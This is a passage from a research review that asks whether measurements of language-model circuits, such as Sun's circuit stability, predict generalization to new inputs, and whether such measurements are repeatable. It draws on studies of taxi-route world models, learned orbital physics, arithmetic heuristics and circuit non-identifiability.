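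*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scores image classifiers on whether their circuits are similar within a class and different between classes. A photograph and a sketch of a dog should activate similar circuits, while a dog and a guitar should activate different ones. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. A model that used the same circuit for every picture would score 0, although it would be perfectly stable by Sun's definition.

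Across 48 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style of picture left out of training. Subtracting the similarity between classes is a sensible correction to Sun's measure, but it is easier to apply to pictures, because their class labels specify which circuits should match and most questions people ask a language model have no such labels.

### Written reasoning

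Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and circuit stability in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models judged statements about sport, such as the false claim that the soccer player Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown. Sun hypothesizes that the prompting helps a model break a problem into simpler parts and reuse the same components for them.

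These questions have no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided them at random into five groups, which Sun acknowledges aren't true subtasks. The result therefore shows that the measured circuit varied less between random samples of the same questions when the model wrote out its reasoning, which isn't quite the same as using one method for different kinds of case. Longer answers may also contribute to the lower variation, because they give the scoring procedure more text to average over. That could make the scores steadier even if the mechanism were no more uniform.

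### Different circuits, same method

Two circuits could carry out the same algorithm in different parts of a network. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found something close to this in three models that accept both text and images. They gave the models five tasks in both forms, such as counting the bananas in a written list or in an image. On average, the circuits for the two forms shared only 18% of their components.

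The team then exchanged parts of the circuits between the two forms. The circuits worked about as well as before when the team swapped the components that process the question or produce the answer. Swapping the components that process the list or the image reduced performance much more. Comparing only which components the circuits contain would not have revealed this difference, because even the interchangeable parts had limited overlap.

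Even for a single task, a model may have many different circuits that can each do it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". They searched for sets of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges already found. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time. These two sets shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%.

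Sun's method scores every edge, so there is no need to choose between such sets. But redundancy can distort the scores. If either of two routes is enough for the task, removing an edge from one may change little, and both routes can then look less important than they are.

Sun accepts that soft circuits don't reflect similarities between algorithms, but considers this an advantage. Sun cites Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, because duplicate mechanisms take more information to describe, and in learning theory a longer description gives a weaker guarantee of performance on new cases. Sun also suggests that anyone interested in algorithms could replace rank correlation with a measure that compares what the parts of a circuit do.

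Simplicity is a reason to prefer a model without duplicate circuits when everything else is equal, but it doesn't show that a model with two circuits will fail. A weaker guarantee allows for more errors but doesn't predict them. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between circuits, which is more informative because it tests whether the difference between the two circuits matters for the task.

### Similar circuits, different methods

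Similar circuits don't prove that a model uses the same method either, because some components may be needed for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits in five models, including Gemma-2-2B, for six tasks, two of which were addition and logical expressions. They used the same scoring method as Sun but scored nodes instead of edges. When the nodes were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit.

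Scoring individual neurons, of which each MLP block has thousands, gave very different results. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. Even two sums look quite different when compared by neurons, although nearly everything looks like one shared mechanism when compared by whole components.

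Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit for another task reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This partly supports Sun's choice of addition as a test case. However, Sun's case studies compare subtasks only with each other, so it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.6 is high without knowing how similar two unrelated tasks would be.

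Scoring edges, the connections between components, may avoid part of the problem, since two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared edges in five models. The circuits for working out "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, although the symbols are different. When the models only had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, they used a different circuit. In this experiment, the circuits depended more on the task than on how the expression was written.

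A more direct test is to find the circuit a model uses on one kind of case and check whether that circuit also solves another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as the sentence about Mary and John with two people or three. They kept one variant's circuit, ablated everything else, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained on the other variant.

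In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for two didn't work on three. Sun's similarity score can't represent this one-way relationship because it is the same in both directions.

Overlap also poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. The median share of edges in common, out of all the edges in either circuit, was 0.54 when transfer worked both ways, 0.55 when it worked one way and 0.45 when it failed both ways. The transfer test is therefore a better way than a similarity score to tell whether two cases use interchangeable mechanisms.

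### Who chooses the subtasks?

Sun drew up the subtasks for addition and logic by hand, from knowledge of how those tasks work. The stability score weights subtasks by how common they are, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which skills are important, but someone still has to choose the partition. In the five-edge example, an evaluator who didn't think of dividing the sums by order would have missed the model's main inconsistency. Taking the lowest score over several partitions helps only if one of them reveals the problem. Adding partitions can then lower a model's score but never raise it, so two models' scores are comparable only if they're computed over the same partitions.

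Sun also replies that even random groups gave useful results in the study of sports questions. Random groups can show how much the measured circuit varies between samples. But if the model uses different methods for two kinds of question, random groups are unlikely to reveal this, because each group will contain a similar mixture of both kinds.

Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit can score well even when it combines two separate mechanisms. They mixed equal numbers of sums and questions about which object is in which box, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles with different circuits. The standard method for finding circuits returned a single circuit for the combined set. On the sums, this circuit preserved 92% of the model's preference for the right answer, the same as a circuit found on sums alone. On the box questions, it preserved 70%, compared with 60% for a circuit found on those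 questions alone.

Their alternative is to group examples by the model's internals. They score the edges separately for each example, and a clustering program groups examples with similar scores. This separated the variants into different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones. The team also set the number of groups in advance in these tests. The method could find a serious split that an evaluator hadn't thought of, but the evaluator would still have to work out what the groups mean and whether they ought to differ.

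### Tests on more models

Sun describes the results as preliminary. The three case studies cover four models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, and the evidence that stability leads to better generalisation is mostly correlational. Chain-of-thought prompting changed stability, but it also changed much else about how the models answered, so it can't isolate the effect of stability on generalisation.

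Later studies have mostly extended Sun's idea instead of repeating the experiments. The closest extension, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on addition and subtraction problems written in digits ("44 + 22") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. These were base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants, so a commercial chatbot would probably do better.

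For each model and format, the team identified a circuit, the 1% of MLP units with the most influence on the answer. On average, a model's English circuit shared about a quarter of its units with the same model's circuit for figures, while the Spanish and Italian circuits shared about 14% and 13%. This ranking matches the languages' order of difficulty. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian. The Italian correlation wasn't statistically significant. With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise, and the English result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

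Better models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other. De Varda and colleagues' results for individual problems are more convincing because they compare each model with itself. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied more on their figures circuit for problems they got right than for those they got wrong, as did 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. A model that hardly used the circuit almost always got the answer wrong, but one that did use it could still fail for other reasons, so the measure predicts failure better than success. The team has no theory of why the link exists or when it should break down.

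On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of its answer predicted which problems it got right better than the circuit measure did. Uncertainty is also easier to measure, because it doesn't require finding any circuits. In English, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in which problems the model got right, and use of the figures circuit accounted for 11.0%. The difference was larger in Spanish (20.4% for uncertainty against 5.3% for the circuit) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit measure still added some information in all three languages, but an evaluator who only wants to know which answers to check would learn more from the model's uncertainty.

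## Does a model's internal organisation predict how it handles new cases?

Circuit stability is one definition of good internal organisation. Other researchers have looked for a consistent map of a city, a single law of motion, or one method that the model reuses wherever it applies. If internal organisation helps explain why models with equal test scores can behave differently under new conditions, measuring it should help predict which models, or which answers, will fail.

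### A street map implied by taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east", and the training data included no map. One model found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, and nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal.

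However, legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a correct map. The paper gives the example of a simplified Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The team therefore compared longer continuations. In the same-place test, two journeys reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination. The same turns are possible from there, so the model should accept the same continuations after both journeys. It accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. In the different-place test, the journeys differ in their current corner or destination. The team found the shortest sequences of turns that are valid after one journey but not the other, and checked whether the model accepted them only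 after the journey for which they are valid.

To see whether a poor map mattered, the team also overrode some of the models' turns with random legal ones, like a driver meeting roadworks. These are the results for three sets of training journeys, where 1 is a perfect score on the first two tests:

| Training journeys | Same place | Different place | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns overridden | 10% overridden | 50% overridden |
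|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Journeys in the first training set averaged just under 40 turns, so overriding 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of the journeys. The first model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make it fail.

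The model with the best map scores also coped best with detours, as the theory predicts. But it was trained on random routes, which wander, so detours would have looked familiar. It also failed the same-place test half the time. The map reconstructed from its directions had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over others. Adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional slips alone don't explain these flaws. Yet the model completed 97% of its routes with half its turns overridden, so a model can have a badly flawed map and still be robust.

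### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws also explained the forces involved and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new orbits, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

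They then used an "inductive bias probe", which tests what a model assumes when it learns something new from a few examples. They trained copies of the model on 100 small artificial datasets. The outputs in each dataset depended only on the state of the solar system (its masses, relative positions and velocities). A model that already organises orbits by state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The orbit model often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

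In a more concrete test, the team trained the model on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), left out distance. When the team gave a simple comparison program the true state, the software recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times.

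The comparison program had an easier task. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no model could calculate the force from the path alone. The team therefore included two true force values from every test orbit in the training data. A separate model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to produce Newton's law.

The five formulas suggest that the model's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but they don't necessarily mean that the model uses five laws. Each sample, which the paper calls a galaxy, was a fresh random draw of 1,000 predictions from the same test set. Software of this kind returns its best formula even when the predictions are mostly error, so different draws can easily produce different formulas.

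The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems, with ten true force values for each, and asked them for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. These models had almost certainly read about Newton's law, but they weren't told the numbers were forces, so they may not have recognised the problem.

Vafa and colleagues report that the probe's scores predict how well a model learns new tasks. Their evidence comes from networks trained first on moves in the board game Othello and then on new questions, such as which player has more pieces. They combine two probe scores, one for treating identical boards alike (R) and one for telling different boards apart (D), into the ratio R/(1 − D), which rises as either score improves. They report that this ratio's correlations with accuracy on three questions were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit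 the plus or minus signs.

Recalculating these correlations from the paper's tables, with trained and untrained networks included, gives almost the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with better ratios tended to do worse on the new questions. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, but among the five trained networks alone the correlations are still about −0.6 to −0.7. The probe can still expose a gap in what a model has learned, but this experiment doesn't support using its combined score to predict performance on new tasks.

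### How the design changed what the model learned

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit model's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, with nothing to indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The model had to learn the layout of space from examples, and it learned distances too roughly to work out a force that depends on them. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to read positions from the model's tokens, the R² was 0.86.

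Fixing the problem with more data would have required a lot of it. According to a rule fitted in a simpler test with waves, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good layout. Enlarging the tokens' internal representations beyond a small size hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The resulting model predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The model no longer had a long curve to fit, but over short time steps, the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's laws.

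A transformer trained only to predict positions can therefore learn about forces, and the 2025 failure came partly from one design choice. But an evaluator who saw only that the predicted orbits were accurate couldn't tell whether a model was fitting ellipses or calculating forces. Researchers also restricted the model to recent positions because they already knew something about the right law, and they won't always have that knowledge in a new field.

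### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture.

One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. Researchers trained a second network with the same layout to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. The two skulls look identical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and later layers build on them, while the copy contains irregular patches and becomes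 symmetrical only at the output.

The team then varied one connection weight at a time. In the examples selected for the paper, the Picbreeder skull opens its mouth or winks, while the copy distorts in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because separate parts do the same job, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They contrast it with a unified and factored organisation, in which each job is done once and kept apart from the others.

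The skull networks have no new cases to handle, since the picture covers every input. Their difference in internal organisation matters when someone alters a network, such as by training it further, so the experiment is better evidence about how easily a network can adapt than about how it will answer an unfamiliar question. It also shows only that gradient descent can produce a disorganised network when training it to copy one picture, which is a very different task from learning from a large body of text.

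The evidence for large models is indirect. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have acquired one general method of adding, or that more training may have covered the gaps between several separate methods. Correct answers alone can't distinguish these explanations.

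Kumar and colleagues' newer examples are also ambiguous. GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. This may be because it used separate procedures for the two, or because it was bad at drawing ape hands. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured organisation to do most harm where training data are scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge, but they don't measure this.

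### Making a network more regular

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by changing a network's organisation during training. Their small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this system, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1.

Networks learning such tasks often show "grokking", where they fit the training examples early but solve unseen ones only much later. In one ordinary run, the transformer fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen ones.

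Sheppard and colleagues added a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct the transformer's internal activity. They trained the transformer both to answer correctly and to make its activity easy to reconstruct, which encourages regular patterns. The median run with the second network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as the median run without it. Both sets of runs used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that also speeds up grokking. Without weight decay, the second network reduced the number of steps more than 100-fold.

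This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the training and measured the effect. However, the ordinary transformer also learned the task eventually, and a simple accuracy test on unseen problems would have exposed its failure during the long delay before it did. The comparison also counts only the transformer's training steps, not the compute used to train the second network. The team leaves open the question of the effect on large language models.

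Ordinary training can also produce well-separated representations without this kind of help. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained networks to predict sequences generated by several hidden parts. If the parts were two dials with ten positions each, a network could track all 100 combinations together, or track each dial separately with only 20 values. The networks learned to track the parts separately, even when they had enough room to track every combination. This result counts against a general claim that ordinary training produces fractured networks, but because these sequences were also artificial, it doesn't show how large language models are organised.

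### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" by ablating individual parts to see which ones affected the answer. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

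Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. Each rule gives a little support to many answers, and the model outputs the one with the most support. In a simplified example, a rule for answers from 150 to 180 and another for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could favour 158.

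The team's program matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Switching off every neuron matched to a particular rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Other rules still supported the right answer, so the model didn't fail completely.

The problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Counting a model's rules would therefore be a poor way to predict its mistakes, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected some of them to come from a shortage of rules.

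The models in this study process each number as a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B. This makes it hard for them to add column by column, as people do, and a model that processes individual digits might work differently.

### When a patchwork is good enough

A model can rely on many narrow rules without any loss to users if the rules together cover every problem users give it. The rules can also combine to solve problems that weren't in the training data. Similarly, the taxi model trained on random routes had a flawed map but handled nearly every detour.

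The argument depends on knowing where people will use the model. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with a sum in the millions, and the taxi models trained on shortest routes failed as soon as drivers left those routes. An evaluator who can predict such changes can test the model on them directly, and will learn more from the results than from a description of the model's internal rules. Internal evidence is more useful for changes that nobody has thought to test.

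Larger models may also avoid these failures, as GPT-4 did with the farm animals. In arithmetic, however, Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules were the main mechanism at every stage of training they tested, from the earliest to the last. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the findings may not hold for newer ones.

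### Predicting wrong answers from internal signals

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing part of a model's mechanism helps predict which answers are wrong. The experiments covered five tasks and mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model completed sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John, in which John gives an apple to someone. To do this, the model works out whether the missing name came first or second.

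The team's main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the internal signal for this position still works on a new sentence. The team copies the signal from that sentence into others that the model has already completed correctly. If the model then chooses the name in the matching position, the team predicts that its answer to the new sentence is right. The check can use the model's own answer to the new sentence, so it doesn't need an answer key.

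Huang and colleagues compared this with two existing approaches. One uses the probability the model gives its own answer. The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity, whether or not that activity affects the answer. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

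On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage. It did best on the sentences about names, but on questions about price ranges it scored 0.91 and a probe scored 0.96. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it scored 0.79 and the model's confidence scored 0.81.

The method did much better when the inputs changed. Across ten such tests, its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, and it came first in eight. When the names came from another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.77 for confidence. When prices changed from dollars to lira, it scored 0.86, while confidence and the probe both scored 0.63. But that result required the researchers to specify how to read the model's answer. A simpler version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.62.

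The method also requires researchers to know something about how the model solves the task. On MMLU they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and the gain was smaller when they added distracting text (0.81 against 0.77 for confidence). The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the scores easy to compare but doesn't match normal use. If 96% of a model's answers are right, as on one of the changed tasks, even a good detector may flag more right answers than wrong ones.

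These results differ from those of de Varda and colleagues, who found that a model's uncertainty predicted arithmetic errors better than its use of a shared circuit did. De Varda and colleagues measured how much the model relied on a set of units, while Huang and colleagues tested whether a particular signal still had its usual effect. That difference may explain why Huang and colleagues' measure did better relative to confidence, but the tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which kind of internal measure predicts better.

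## Are measurements of internal mechanisms repeatable enough to grade a model?

So far, circuit measurements seem repeatable enough to show some large differences between tasks within one small model, but there is no good evidence yet that they are repeatable enough to rank one model above another. Suppose a researcher finds that a model's circuits for two kinds of problem have a similarity of 0.6. The model may use partly different methods for them, or the measurement may be so noisy that two batches of the same problem would also score 0.6. To tell which, the researcher has to know how similar the circuits are when the same kind of problem is measured twice.

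### One task, a hundred datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as a statistical estimate that, like an opinion poll result, would change with another sample. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (which has about a billion parameters) and a version of that Llama model trained further to follow instructions. The models had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, choose a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and name a later year than the one in the prompt.

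The team first measured the exact effects of single connections, or edges, in GPT-2. They replaced the signal on one edge at a time, for one prompt at a time, and recorded how much the output changed. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 1.0 would commonly range from 0.5 to 1.5. When they repeated the measurement with a fast gradient approximation from the same family as Sun's, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

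This variation would matter little if researchers only wanted averages. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation between 50% and 100% of the mean gives a standard error of 5% to 10% of the mean. But when software turns the averages into a circuit, it keeps only the highest-scoring edges, and an edge just above the cutoff in one sample can fall below it in the next.

To compare the resulting circuits, the team used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have 25 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The team then made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. In further tests they generated fresh datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. These are the averages, along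 with how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit disagreed with full model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 is better than it sounds, because two circuits of the same size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. At an overlap of 0.80, they share about 89%.

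The three averages also cover different cases. The first two cover eight pairings of a model with a task, while the paraphrase average covers only five, because the team didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. On those five pairings, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. One of the three pairings without paraphrases, GPT-2 on verbs, had a perfect overlap of 1.00 in every comparison. Its circuits supposedly gave exactly the same probabilities as the full model but disagreed with it on 8% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile. The average overlap for resampled prompts across the other seven pairings is 0.50.

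Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because statisticians use resampling to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change, even though individual edges differ. But the original and new datasets may differ in some other way. On the sentences about names, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts with resampled data and only 15% with new data. Ordinary sampling error is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so 0.56 may overstate how much circuits vary from sample to sample.

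Some circuits were fairly repeatable but still wrong. On verbs, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an above-average overlap of 0.66 under resampling, but gave a different answer from the full model on 80% of prompts. In test theory terms, this measurement is more reliable than most of the others but has very little validity.

### How the analyst's choices change the circuit

Researchers must also choose what signal replaces the original and how to combine scores across prompts. For the instruction-trained Llama model on the task about years, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced one of 10. They shared three edges, an overlap of 0.09. On the sentences about names, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge, an overlap of 0.07.

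Part of the disagreement comes from size, since a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 28-edge one by more than 0.36. But the usual check gave no reason to prefer either circuit, because both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts in the task about years. The choice of settings mattered less in the task about verbs, where the lowest overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.53.

When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 on the task about years, the 330 resulting circuits together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. More than 98% of the edges were therefore absent from every circuit. The circuits varied in which of the remaining edges they included, and only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, and the team acknowledges that a weighted measure might reveal a stable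 core.

They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Only GPT-2 on verbs, the pairing with the puzzling figures, passed. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two seven-edge circuits that each have one edge the other lacks share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75, and fail. Two 25-edge circuits can each have two such edges and still pass, because they share 23 of 27 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.85.

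The study covers one family of approximations, three simple language tasks and small models, and exact measurements were feasible only for GPT-2 on two of the tasks. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to have similar problems because nearly all of them average scores over a limited dataset and then apply a cutoff. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### When several circuits explain a behaviour equally well

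More data can remove only part of this instability. Sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but a model may also contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well. In that case, which statisticians call non-identifiability, no amount of data on the behaviour can distinguish between them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking whether the first input alone is 1 or the second alone is. The team tried every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of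 the network. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its units as logical steps, such as "and" and "or".

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if intervening on them changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on a network usually gives stronger evidence than observing it, but here it couldn't settle which algorithm the network used.

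The median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it rules out few explanations, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does very little. Training one network on several logical functions together reduced the number of readings, at least up to four functions. But the problem persists in larger networks. A network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In the earlier GPT-2 example, two circuits that shared only 4.1% of their edges could each complete the sentences about names.

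An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may accept any circuit that works, and Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable. But a working circuit isn't enough to grade a model on whether it uses one mechanism. If either of two circuits could explain both of two subtasks, the circuit-finding software might select a different one for each and make a single mechanism look like two. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't reliably solve this, since several may be equally small, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an explanation.

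An evaluator can partly separate noise from non-identifiability by measuring circuits on larger and larger datasets. If the overlap between independent measurements keeps rising, the disagreement was mostly noise. If it levels off well below 1, several circuits may fit equally well. Even a high overlap doesn't prove that only one circuit exists, because software with fixed settings may select the same one of several candidates every time. In the 2026 study, GPT-2's overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. Switching between distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but Méloux and colleagues note that a few edges near the cutoff could also produce it.

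### How noise lowers a similarity score

Sun's circuit stability uses no cutoff, so the Jaccard figures don't measure how noisy Sun's scores are. But those scores are rank correlations, which depend largely on the order of thousands of minor edges, and noise can easily change that order.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom Sun's rank correlation is named, worked out in 1904 how noise affects a correlation. His attenuation formula is

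observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the correlation between two independent attempts to measure the same thing. If two subtasks use identical mechanisms, the true correlation is 1. If each measurement has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be only about 0.6. The formula assumes that the errors are random and independent, and for rank correlations it is only approximate.

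An observed similarity of 0.6 could therefore reflect very different true similarities:

| Reliability of each measurement | True similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |

The observed score also depends on how many problems the evaluator uses. By a related formula of Spearman's, doubling the number of problems raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75, and quadrupling it raises the reliability to about 0.86. Two evaluators could therefore give the same model different stability scores simply because one tested it on more problems.

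To correct for this, an evaluator needs a repeat-measurement baseline. For each subtask, the evaluator would find the model's soft circuit on two separate batches of problems and correlate the results. A correlation of 0.6 between different subtasks is no evidence of different mechanisms if two batches of the same subtask also correlate at 0.6, but it is strong evidence that something differs if those batches correlate at 0.95. The baseline would also improve Sun's average, which counts each subtask's similarity to itself as 1, as if the measurement were perfect.

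Errors can also raise the score. If the gradient approximation overrates the same edges in every subtask, two different mechanisms will look more alike than they are, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the mistake. A researcher would have to compare some of the approximate edge scores with exact ones to detect it.

### Is there a baseline for the addition circuits?

Sun's paper and appendices don't report how similar two independently measured circuits for the same kind of sum would be, though they do describe the approximation, the hardware and the treatment of answers longer than one token. Without that baseline, the threshold of 0.6 that Sun used to sort sums into families is hard to interpret.

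Two of Sun's other experiments come closer to providing a baseline. For logical expressions, Sun measured stability separately for those with and without parentheses before mixing the two groups. This gave some idea of the normal variation within each group, although each group also contained expressions of different lengths. For sports questions, the five random groups were in effect repeated measurements of one task. But these experiments used other models, so they can't supply the missing baseline for addition in Gemma-2-2B.

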